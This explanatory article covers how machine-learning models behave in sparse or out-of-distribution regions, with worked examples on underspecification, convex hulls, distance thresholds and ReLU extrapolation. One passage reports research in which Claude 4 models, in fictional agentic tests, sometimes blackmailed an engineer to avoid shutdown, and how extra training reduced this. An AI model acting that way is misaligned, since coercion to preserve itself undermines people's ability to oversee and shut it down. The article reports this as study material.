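# How AI models behave in regions of their learned space with little or no training data

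## Labels, learned representations and three senses of "undefined"

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the function reproduces a collection of examples. The trained function returns an output for every input of the right format, whether or not the examples contained anything similar. For example, a program that learned to sort photographs into cats and dogs will also label a photograph of a teapot as one or the other. Researchers call inputs out-of-distribution when they come from a different source than the training data or occur with different frequencies. Often nobody has decided what a model should do with these inputs, and its output depends on its architecture, its training procedure and patterns it learned from other inputs.

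This matters to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as their makers intend, because a widely used system keeps encountering situations its makers did not foresee. People often call behaviour in those situations "undefined", but the word covers at least three different conditions. These are easy to confuse, and telling them apart requires a clear understanding of what training does and does not determine.

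### Fitting a function to examples

Suppose the examples are three points on a graph: (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Almost anyone would draw the straight line f(x) = x through them. But take the family

f(x) = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2),

where c can be any number. At each of the three examples one of the factors x, (x − 1) and (x − 2) equals zero, so the added term vanishes and every member of the family passes exactly through all three points. Away from the points the members part company:

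| Input x | Output with c = 0 | Output with c = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 51 |

At x = 1.5 the product is 1.5 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.375, so adding eight times the product lowers the line's value by 3. At x = 3 the product is 6, so adding eight times the product raises the line's value by 48.

Interpolation means producing outputs between known examples, and extrapolation means producing them beyond those examples. Extrapolation is generally considered riskier, and the polynomial shows part of the reason. The product x(x − 1)(x − 2) stays within about 0.385 of zero between x = 0 and x = 2, but reaches 720 at x = 10. If c is known to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the line is wrong by at most 0.04 at x = 1.5 but could be wrong by as much as 72 at x = 10. Without a known bound on c, interpolation is no safer than extrapolation, because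 c can be chosen to give any value at x = 1.5.

Every c fits the three points equally well, so the limit on c must come from knowledge of the process behind the data or from the learning procedure. For example, a procedure that always returns the lowest-degree polynomial through the points will return the straight line. A procedure's inductive bias is whatever makes it select one function over others that fit the data equally well. More data does not fully solve the problem. A fourth example at (3, 3) rules out every c except zero, but adding any multiple of x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) to the line gives a function that still fits all four points.

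A neural network is a function of this sort with millions or billions of parameters in place of c. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) formalize how two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, can both perform well on the training data and still differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on inductive bias and on random effects such as the parameters' starting values. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that networks with equivalent training performance may even compute their outputs in essentially different ways. This is one aspect of what the field calls underspecification.

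### What counts as a label

The outputs in the three examples were labels. A label is any training signal that indicates what the output should be for an input. In older machine learning, a person usually supplied it, for example by writing "cat" under a picture. Language models get their labels in several other forms. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models are a good example because the institute published the data for every stage of training.

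*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training that began with pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The label at each position is the next token, so nobody has to annotate the text. The next stage was fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, targeted dataset. The version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step first learned to imitate worked responses. It then learned from 200,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The team marked them without human judges, always preferring the answer from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, to the one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts, in which the model produced answers and received a score, called the reward, for each. For mathematics, a rule-based checker returned 1 if the answer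 matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For open-ended chat, another language model graded the answer between 0 and 1 without a reference answer.

All of these are labels, but they carry very different amounts of information. A next-token label records what a writer put next. A preference label ranks two answers but doesn't show whether either is good. A reward of 0 in mathematics marks an answer as wrong without indicating the right one. When a model does the grading, the label is itself the output of a trained function, and the answers being graded may be far from that function's own training examples.

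### Representations and semantic space

On a number line, 1.5 is clearly near the examples and 10 is not. For sentences we need another notion of distance, and the network provides one. Each layer turns its input into a representation, a list of numbers (a vector) that becomes the next layer's input. The representation of a particular input is also called an activation. Modern language models compute each token's vector from the surrounding tokens as well as the token itself, so the same word gets different vectors in different contexts (*Concept Representations in Vector Space*, 2026). Inputs with related meanings tend to have vectors that are close together. The space of these vectors is the model's semantic space.

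Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, measured how closely that geometry follows human ideas of meaning in two Llama models, whose vectors are 3,072 and 8,192 numbers long. They gave each model four prompts about each of 360 words, such as a request to define the word, and averaged the activations from a middle layer into one vector per word. They built each axis, such as beautiful–ugly, by averaging the vector differences between the words in ten pairs of opposites. They then compared each word's position along 32 such axes with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. Across the axes, the correlations ranged from a little above 0.3 to above 0.8.

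The axes were also far from independent. If all 32 had been at right angles, any three directions would have accounted for about 9% of the variance among them. The top three accounted for more than 45% in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger. A change aimed at one property can therefore move others that lie in a similar direction. When the researchers pushed a word's vector towards "beautiful", the model's rating of that word also shifted on other scales, roughly in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the axes. These shifts were much smaller in the larger model, though deliberate pushes along a single axis also moved it less.

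A sparse region is a part of input space or semantic space with few or no labelled examples nearby. "Few" and "nearby" are hard to define in a space of thousands of dimensions. Distance also depends on the layer, so two inputs may be close together in one layer and far apart in another. In experiments on next-token prediction, *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) reports that geometry near the output mostly follows the labels, while semantic structure can stay visible in earlier and intermediate layers.

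### What "undefined" can mean

A trained model gives an output for every input in the right format. Once c = 8, the value at x = 3 is exactly 51. "Undefined" must therefore describe how the function relates to its training data, or to what somebody wanted from it, rather than the function alone. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about a model's task: "Tasks are not inherent to the data; they are always defined by humans."

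Programmers have a similar idea. The C standard defines undefined behaviour as behaviour "for which this document imposes no requirements". One example is writing to position 42 of a five-element array. The program still does something, but the standard doesn't guarantee what. Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft for the standard committee, describes some cases that look dependable. On most machines a signed integer that grows too large wraps round to a negative value, and programmers come to count on this. They might write the test x + 1 > x to catch the overflow. But a compiler may assume that overflow never happens, so many compilers delete the test, and the fault often shows up only at higher optimisation settings than the ones used during development. Svoboda advises against trusting a program on one platform because it worked on another.

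The comparison with C is limited because nobody has a list of a neural network's undefined cases, and usually nobody chose to leave them undefined. The C standard lists undefined cases in an annex, and the committee left many of them undefined on purpose, for speed or simplicity.

"Undefined" behaviour can mean three things, each of which can occur without the other two. Behaviour is undetermined when functions that fit the training data equally well give different results. It is unspecified when no designer, rule or written specification establishes what should happen. (In C, "unspecified" refers more narrowly to a choice among options that the standard offers.) It is unpredictable when nobody can tell what it will be before running the model.

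The three-point example can show behaviour that is undetermined but still specified and predictable. Suppose an engineer specifies that the output should always equal the input, and uses the procedure that returns the lowest-degree polynomial fitting the points. The points leave the value at x = 3 undetermined, since c = 0 and c = 8 fit equally well. But the specification gives 3, and anyone who knows the procedure can predict that it will return 3.

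Real systems show the gap between undetermined and unspecified less comfortably. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts the case of a game-playing agent that received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. During training, collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level nearly always went together, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked dialogues about evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6, each with exactly two unknowns whose values the model had to ask for. It went on to handle one unknown and three unknowns correctly. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" The ten dialogues fit the rule "ask for whatever is unknown" and also the rule "ask at least once before answering". The prompt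 did specify what to do, since it included an instruction to give the value once all variables were known. (These examples stood in the prompt and not in the training data, but the logic is the same.)

Unspecified behaviour on its own is more mundane. A company might fine-tune a chatbot on many thousands of answers by contractors who all happen to use British spelling. No guideline mentions spelling, and nobody decided which spelling the chatbot should use. But on ordinary questions, every function that fits those answers well will write "colour", so the data determine the behaviour, and anyone who has read a few of the answers could predict it.

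Behaviour can be unpredictable even when the data determine it and the specification covers it. Take a model with one parameter, f(x) = r·x(1 − x), and one exact example, in which the input 0.5 has the output 0.975. That example forces r = 3.9. Suppose the specification requires the result of applying f a thousand times in a row, starting from 0.3. No known formula gives the thousandth value directly, so one has to compute it step by step, and small rounding errors grow until the computed value is no longer accurate.

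In practice, "unpredictable" often has a weaker meaning. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, for example, describes the effects of some narrow fine-tuning as "hard to predict from the training set alone", which leaves room for predictions that also draw on knowledge of the model. The three senses of "undefined" need different remedies. More labels can settle undetermined behaviour, but a company still has to decide what it wants its chatbot to do. Even a complete specification would not have prevented Gopher's question about the 6.

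### Two kinds of coverage

A language model is trained on at least two kinds of label, and a region of its learned space can have many of one kind and few of the other. Pretraining coverage is how much text on a subject the model has learned to continue. Behavioural coverage is how much signal it has received about how to act when the subject comes up. For example, a model may have been trained on thousands of pages about poisons, with a next-token label at every word, but have no fine-tuning example that bears on what to do when someone asks about one.

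The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a language model learns most of its knowledge in pretraining and that later training merely brings it to the surface. On this view, the imbalance matters more than it would if fine-tuning rebuilt the model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes the hypothesis measurable. It defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, then estimates how much shorter that program can be when it has access to a model's weights. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the paper uses the lengths of real programs as upper bounds. The tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, and for some of them a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. With models that had only been pretrained,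 reaching the best scores typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training reduced that size dramatically.

Critics of the hypothesis reply that performance on many tasks keeps rising through a good deal of fine-tuning, and that the three tasks provide little evidence about conduct. But if fine-tuning mostly selects among things a model can already do, then pretraining presumably determines what the model does where fine-tuning gave no signal.

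In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic describe how they came to think that something like this had happened to the Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios where the models worked on their own with software tools, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that a gap in the training data was largely responsible. The vast majority of the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful and harmless was ordinary chat without tool use, while pretraining had probably included plenty of science fiction about AIs that behave badly. They hypothesise that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs act in such stories.

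Several of their results fit the explanation that a gap in training caused the misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them specifically about blackmail, significantly lowered the rate of misconduct, although such stories are next-token data and don't demonstrate chat behaviour. Adding tool definitions to the harmlessness training also helped substantially, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. These results don't prove that the gap was the original cause, since a remedy can work without reversing what went wrong, but accidental reward explains them less well.

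In the same experiments, one of the best datasets was just 3 million tokens of chat in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. It contained no tools and no dilemma for the AI itself, yet it worked as well as some 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the test. Behavioural labels can evidently affect behaviour in settings that look nothing like the labelled examples, so a list of the topics and formats in a fine-tuning dataset is a poor guide to which regions it leaves uncovered.

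## What interpolation means in high dimensions and when a region counts as sparse

On a number line, a point lies between the examples if it has an example on each side. The usual way to extend this to more dimensions is with the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, where the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. For points on a line, the hull is the segment from the lowest to the highest, and for points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. By the textbook definition, a model interpolates when its input falls inside the hull of the training inputs and extrapolates when it falls outside.

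Defining a sparse region as anything outside the hull doesn't work well in high dimensions, because nearly every input would count as sparse. Some engineers do treat the hull as the limit of where a model is valid, a practice that *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces to a 1994 proposal for neural networks. For example, software that searches for the best settings for a factory can confine its search to the hull.

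### Why new points fall outside the hull

A point lies outside the hull exactly when it extends further than every training point in some direction. With more dimensions, there are more directions in which this can happen. If each coordinate of each point is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a new point in 100 dimensions will be about √100 = 10 units from the origin. How far each training point extends in the new point's direction is a single draw from the same bell curve, and the largest of a million such draws is about 5. The new point is therefore outside the hull, even though it came from the same distribution as the training points. It would take about 10²³ training points before one was likely to extend as far.

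*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that extrapolation is normal in machine learning, and that "interpolation almost surely never happens" on any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the test points come from the training distribution, because most of the volume lies near the boundary.

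The theorem that Balestriero and colleagues cite concerns points spread evenly through a ball. As they state it, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull if there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d training points, where d is the number of dimensions, and almost certainly inside if there are more. For d = 100, the threshold would be about 11 trillion training points.

The original theorem says something slightly different, and the correct version helps their case. Bárány and Füredi's *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (1988) is about the chance that every point in a sample is a corner of the hull, with none inside. That chance falls from near 1 to near 0 once the sample reaches roughly 2^(d/2) points, when the first few interior points appear. For a single new point to have a good chance of landing inside, the hull must fill most of the ball. *A note on volume thresholds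 for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) gives the threshold for this as about d^(d/2) points, which is 10¹⁰⁰ for d = 100. For a solid cube, it is about 2.139^d, or 10³³ for the same d. These formulas describe the limit of large d, so the figures are rough, but no dataset comes close to them.

The number of samples needed to keep new points inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) that contains all the data. Images have thousands of pixels but vary in far fewer ways, yet they can still require a very large sample if that flat space has many dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues tested the effect of dimension on synthetic data. When they drew points from a curve that bends through d dimensions, the sample needed grew exponentially with d, even though a single number is enough to locate any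 point on the curve. When they drew points from a flat four-dimensional slice of a larger space, adding dimensions to the surrounding space did not change the sample needed.

They found the same pattern in three sets of real images: MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits, and the photograph collections CIFAR and ImageNet. The share of test images inside the training hull fell exponentially as they considered more pixels. They then turned to a learned space, using the 512-number representations from an image network trained on ImageNet. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 numbers at random and measured the share of test images inside the hull:

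| Dataset | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Dropping coordinates can move a point into the hull but never out of it, so the shares of points inside the hull cannot be higher when all 512 numbers are used.

Networks classify many such images well, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that falling outside the hull does little to predict how a model will perform. That seems right, but it is a stronger objection to the hull as a measure than to the older belief that networks do best near their training data, because a point can be outside the hull without being far away. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) puts the extent of extrapolation for CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of CIFAR, at about 27% of the hull's diameter. It explains the good performance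 by arguing that the class boundaries a model learns inside the hull have limited room to become inaccurate before they reach the test images.

### Hull membership inside a network

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts Balestriero and colleagues' geometry but objects to the space in which they applied it. He imagines two neurons that each respond most strongly at one position along a line, with the response fading on either side. On the line, a position between two training positions is inside their hull. But if we plot one neuron's response against the other's, the line becomes a curve, and the same position is off the straight segment joining the two training points, so it is outside their hull even though the data haven't changed.

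To look for such a hidden line in real networks, Bonnasse-Gahot trained small image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and recorded the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer. He compressed them with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. When he put the reconstructions back into the classifier, four to eight numbers in the middle layer were enough to preserve its accuracy, and more accurate classifiers needed fewer. In that compressed space, the vast majority of test images were inside the training hull.

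With 16 numbers, only about half of the test images were inside the hull, so he could compare hull membership with distance as predictors of a correct answer. Distance to the nearest training example was the better predictor, while hull membership had no consistent effect across networks and datasets. The networks usually got images close to the training data right, even outside the hull, and made errors more often on images far from it, even inside the hull. Some distance measures did not follow this pattern for one type of network on CIFAR-10, but those networks performed poorly in general.

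The claim that these networks interpolate depends on the autoencoder's coordinates, because a curved change of coordinates can move points into or out of a hull. The finding about distance is more robust because it also appeared in the original 128 numbers, but it comes from small classifiers and ordinary test images, where the images furthest from the rest may just be badly written digits.

More recent work tends to rely less on the hull. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks both sides are probably right, because most predictions are extrapolation by the hull definition but close to interpolation on the curved, lower-dimensional surface near which natural data lie. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes interpolation as prediction where the training data are dense enough, without referring to the hull.

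### A ring of data

Whether a point is inside the hull can also be a misleading guide to its distance from the data in two dimensions. If 1,000 labelled points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the centre is inside their hull, so predicting its label counts as interpolation. But the nearest labelled example is 1 unit away, while neighbouring examples on the circle are only 0.006 apart. Predicting the label of a point at radius 1.01 counts as extrapolation, even though there is an example about 0.01 away.

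Enlarging the hull, as some engineers have proposed in response to Balestriero and colleagues, would admit the point at radius 1.01, but the empty centre would still count as inside. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020) address this problem in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*. They work in chemical engineering, where data can have holes or fall into separate clusters, and their method looks for these first. It links every pair of points closer together than some distance ε, fills in any triangle whose three sides are all linked, and repeats this for larger and larger ε. On the ring, a closed loop forms when ε reaches about 0.006 and doesn't fill in until ε is about 1.73. A hole that lasts over such a wide range is unlikely to be an accident of spacing. When the method finds a hole or separate clusters, it replaces the hull with a boundary fitted around the data.

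### Defining a sparse region by distance

The ring and Bonnasse-Gahot's results both suggest defining sparse regions by distance. Choose a set of labelled examples, a space in which to represent inputs, a way of measuring distance in that space, and a threshold τ. An input x is in a sparse region if

D_k(x) > τ,

where D_k(x) is the distance from x to its k-th nearest labelled example. With k = 1, one stray or mislabelled example is enough to make its surroundings count as covered, so a larger k is more cautious.

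Chemists use rules like this for models that predict a compound's properties from its structure. *In Silico Identification of Anti-SARS-CoV-2 Medicinal Plants Using Cheminformatics and Machine Learning* treats a prediction as unreliable if the compound's nearest neighbour in the training set is further than D + Zσ. D and σ describe the distances among the training compounds (conventionally, their mean and standard deviation), and Z is 0.5 by default. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* tested several kinds of rule on such models. The convex hull and a rule based on probability density excluded the most test compounds, which limited the models' usefulness. Distance rules excluded a more reasonable number, but some let through compounds on which the models did worse.

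Whether the ring's empty centre counts as sparse depends on which distances are used to set the threshold. The distance between two randomly chosen examples on the ring has a mean of about 1.27 and a standard deviation of about 0.62. If D and σ come from all pairs of examples, the chemists' threshold is about 1.58, and the centre counts as covered. A threshold based on each example's distance to its nearest neighbour would be close to 0.006, and the centre would count as sparse.

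Even the choice of units can change which training example is nearest to a new input. Suppose a model's inputs are people's heights and weights, and a new person is 1.70 m tall and weighs 70 kg. One training example is 1.90 m and 71 kg, and another is 1.71 m and 75 kg. With heights in metres, the first example is nearer, at a distance of 1.02 against 5.0. With heights in centimetres, the second is nearer, at 5.1 against 20. A network's representations have no agreed units, and training determines how far each feature of an input moves the representation vector.

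The choice of labels matters as well, since a region with dense pretraining coverage can still be sparse in behavioural coverage.

A sparse region isn't necessarily one where the model is wrong. How quickly errors grow with distance depends on how smooth the true function is and on whether the learning procedure suits it. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that for sufficiently smooth functions, errors in certain regions beyond the training data can shrink at the same rate as errors within it as the number of examples grows. What distance measures is how little the nearby labels constrain the answer. (Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs use it as a score for that reason.)

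### What coverage costs

Collecting more examples can fill sparse regions, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If we divide each axis into ten cells and want one example in every cell, we need 100 examples in two dimensions and ten billion in ten dimensions. The mathematician Richard Bellman named this problem the curse of dimensionality.

High dimensionality also makes "nearby" less useful. If data are spread evenly through a ten-dimensional cube, a smaller cube that holds 1% of them must span 63% of the range on every axis. Distances also become more alike. The standard deviation of the distance between two random points is nearly half the mean in a square, but only about 2% of the mean in a 1,000-dimensional cube. The nearest example is then not much nearer than the furthest, so a small change in τ can reclassify almost every input from covered to sparse.

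These figures assume that the coordinates vary independently, and in real data they usually don't. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to locate a point within it. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, gives the example of mobile phone positions plotted in three dimensions. They all fall near the surface of the Earth, so two numbers are enough. (The centre of the Earth is inside their convex hull, much like the centre of the ring.)

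When inputs stay near the surface where the data lie, the number of examples needed to cover it depends on its intrinsic dimension. If that dimension is four, filling a grid with ten cells in each direction takes 10,000 examples, so a set of 50,000 training images is large enough in principle. With eight dimensions, the same grid takes 100 million examples, and 50,000 images would be enough for only about four cells in each direction. So even the low dimensions that Bonnasse-Gahot found don't guarantee dense coverage.

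Intrinsic dimension also explains how most test images can be outside the hull and still be close to training data. A curve can bend through hundreds of dimensions, so that nearly every new point on it is outside the hull of the training examples, even when every point on the curve is close to one of them.

Low intrinsic dimension does not help with inputs that lie off the surface. Ord proposes the word "hyperpolation" for estimating a function outside the flat space that contains the data, and suggests extending it to curved surfaces. Models often fail badly there. For example, Freeborn recounts an experiment in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network on a few even numbers to return whatever number it received. It worked for other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. If the network receives each number as a row of binary digits, the last digit is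 0 in every training example, so every odd number lies in a direction in which the data never varied. The same error looks like a failure to interpolate on the number line, where 7 lies between 6 and 8.

### Whether language models have a training distribution to be outside of

For language models, a more basic objection is that nobody knows how to draw the boundary of a training distribution over long sequences of tokens. When the input is a single number, we can state the range that the training data covered. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of just 20 tokens, and Olmo 3's pretraining data contained at most 5.9 trillion tokens. Almost every long prompt is therefore new, including the many that models handle well.

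Counting token changes doesn't give a useful distance between texts either. Adding the word "not" can reverse a request, while a paraphrase can keep the same request even if it changes every word. A low probability under the model is not independent evidence that the training data didn't cover a text, because the trained model produces that probability.

The objection refutes the idea of a single boundary with all the familiar text on one side. More modest comparisons are still valid if it is clear what is being compared. For example, one can train a classifier to tell a sample of the training text from a sample of users' prompts. If it does better than chance on texts it hasn't seen, the two sources differ, and the prompts are out-of-distribution in the ordinary statistical sense. This result doesn't show whether any particular prompt is unfamiliar.

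For a particular prompt, the distance definition still works once someone has chosen the labels and the space. For example, one can measure how far a new prompt's activation at a given layer is from that of the nearest prompt in Olmo 3's preference data. The result depends on the layer and on whether one uses the last token's vector or an average over all tokens. The distance is also only as meaningful as the space's geometry, which matched human ratings unevenly in the two Llama models described earlier.

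Developers can also check coverage one feature at a time, by counting how many training examples are in Welsh, run to more than 50,000 tokens or involve software tools. The shortage of tool use in Claude 4's harmlessness training was a gap in one such feature. These counts are easy to make, but someone has to think of the feature first, and it may not be the one that affects the model's behavior. The ethical-advice chats that improved Claude's conduct were very different in format from the test scenarios, but they were presumably much closer to them in whatever space governs the model's conduct.

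## What a neural network computes away from its training data

The distance from an input to the nearest labelled examples indicates how little those examples constrain the output, but not what the output will be. We can work out the output by hand for one common kind of network, whose units apply a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit). This function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

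### One straight piece per region

With a single input x and one hidden layer, such a network computes

N(x) = c + a₁·max(0, w₁x + b₁) + a₂·max(0, w₂x + b₂) + …,

with one term for each hidden unit. A unit contributes zero on one side of the point x = −b/w and a straight line on the other. At that point, the unit's breakpoint, the slope of N can change. Between neighbouring breakpoints no unit switches on or off, so N is a straight line.

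With more inputs, each unit switches on or off along a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and these boundaries divide the input space into flat-sided regions. All inputs in a region switch on the same units. The units that are off contribute nothing, so within a region each layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed constants. The layers therefore combine into a single affine map, N(x) = Vx + k, where each region has its own matrix V and vector k. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write out V and k for networks of any depth and note that the convolutional layers in image networks fit the same description.

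Suppose the target is f(x) = x² and the training inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The network

N(x) = max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2) + 2·max(0, x − 3)

passes through all five points, with slopes of 1, 3, 5 and 7 between them. At x = 1.5 it returns 2.5 where the true value is 2.25, an error of 0.25. Beyond x = 4 it continues at slope 7, so at x = 10 it returns 16 + 6 × 7 = 58, where the true value is 100. At x = −10 every unit is off and it returns 0, where the true value is again 100.

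The error between two points where the network matches the target depends on how far apart they are and how sharply the target bends. Call the points p and q, and let h = q − p. For x², the straight line between them is (p + q)x − pq, which lies above the curve by

(p + q)x − pq − x² = (x − p)(q − x).

This gap is largest at the midpoint, where it equals (h/2)² = h²/4. The second derivative f″ measures how sharply a curve bends. For x² it is 2 everywhere, so the largest gap is h²·f″/8. In the same way, a parabola whose second derivative is M departs from its chord by at most h²·M/8. A curve that never bends more sharply than that parabola cannot depart further from its own chord, because the parabola's gap minus the curve's gap is zero at both ends and never bends upwards in between. So for any smooth target,

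largest error ≤ h²·max|f″|/8.

In the example, h = 1 and f″ = 2, which gives the error of 0.25 found at x = 1.5. Halving the spacing would divide the error by four. No such bound holds past the last training point, x = 4. At a distance s beyond it, the error is s + s², which grows without limit as s increases.

### What more data changes

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, studied how a network uses extra data inside the training range. They trained networks with 12 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3, using 5, 10, 25 or 150 evenly spaced examples, and counted the breakpoints where the slope changed noticeably. The counts were 10, 10, 11 and 12, while the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. Each unit can supply at most one breakpoint, so 12 is the maximum. Most of the eightfold improvement came from placing the breakpoints better.

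Trained networks also don't place their straight pieces perfectly. The pieces need not touch the curve at their ends, and lowering a chord by half its largest gap from the curve halves the largest error, to h²·max|f″|/16. In a separate experiment on x² with 24 trained networks of eight different widths, every network's error was between 1.3 and 14.9 times this value.

The curse of dimensionality affects the number of pieces needed as well as the number of examples. With d inputs, the number of pieces needed for an error of ε grows like ε^(−d/2). Making the error a hundred times smaller therefore requires ten times as many pieces with one input, and ten billion times as many with ten inputs.

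### Beyond the training range

A network has finitely many regions, so a straight path away from the origin eventually enters one it never leaves, where the output follows a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this happens soon beyond the training data. They proved it for two-layer ReLU networks of unlimited width, trained in very small steps. Along any direction from the origin, the slope approaches a constant, with a discrepancy of order 1/t at distance t. In their experiments with ordinary networks, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions just outside the training range, so the networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots.

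The networks could extrapolate linear targets, provided the training data lay in every direction from the origin. When one input was fixed in the training data, or had only one sign, the errors were much larger. A set of photographs can have the same kind of gap, for example if camels appear only in deserts.

According to Rocha and colleagues, a network can extrapolate a function correctly only if it can represent the function and its training data include every bend. A ReLU network trained on both sides of zero extrapolates |x| almost perfectly because the data include the function's only bend. The same network could represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but after training on three of them it would not produce the other 47.

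Many language models use smoother functions than ReLU, such as GELU, which multiplies its input by the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below it. A GELU unit's output is almost zero for large negative inputs and almost a straight line for large positive ones. Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network with 64 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3 and found that its output grew without limit on both sides. The 34 units with positive input weights dominated on the right, and the 30 with negative weights dominated on the left. At x = 200 and x = −200 the network returned about 1,100 and 1,180, where the target is 40,000. In a wider test, 14 of 15 GELU networks grew on both sides, and the exception had ended training with only positive input weights.

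They also trained a network of sigmoid units, which level off in both directions. Its output levelled off too, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest value in the training data was 9. So someone who knows the activation function can usually predict the curve's shape far from the data, but has to measure its slope or height.

### How a classifier becomes certain

A classifier computes a number called a logit for each class, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes, A and B, the probability of A is

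1 / (1 + e^(−(z_A − z_B))),

so only the difference between the logits matters. Suppose that along some direction, at distance t from the origin, the logits are z_A = 0.5t and z_B = 0.3t. Their difference is 0.2t. At t = 1 the classifier gives A a probability of 55%, at t = 10 it gives 88%, and at t = 50 it gives 99.995%. No training example need lie anywhere near t = 50. The certainty comes from two straight lines moving apart.

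Hein and colleagues proved in 2018 that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% as inputs move away from the training data in almost every direction, as long as no two classes have logits with identical slopes in any region. Dividing the logits by a constant, a standard way to make a classifier less confident, only moves the same confidence further out, ten times further if the constant is 10.

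They contrast this with an older design, the radial basis function network, in which each unit's output depends on the input's distance from one training example and falls to zero as that distance grows. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so the network gives each class nearly the same probability. The two designs can fit the same training labels and still give opposite kinds of answers far from the training data.

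The theorem applies only when inputs can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. However, they found that networks also made high-confidence predictions on images made of noise.

### Drift towards the best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues report nearly the reverse in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023, presented at ICLR 2024). As high-dimensional inputs became less like the training data, their networks' predictions tended to approach a constant. That constant was often close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimize average training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data, and for a network trained on squared error, it is the average label.

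They tested this on eight datasets, with three loss functions and with both convolutional networks and transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. They scored how unusual each test set was by training a separate classifier to tell it from the training data. Predictions were generally closer to the constant on test sets with higher scores. Some of the networks predicted a mean and a spread, and their predicted spread grew on unusual inputs. Shrinking outputs therefore don't explain every case, though they could explain the results for classifiers, since equal logits give equal probabilities.

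The evidence has some weaknesses. The results are averages over whole test sets, so a network could still be confidently wrong on individual inputs. In the only text dataset, a collection of Amazon reviews, the researchers kept only the out-of-distribution reviews that the model had misclassified, and a model is likely to be less confident about those anyway.

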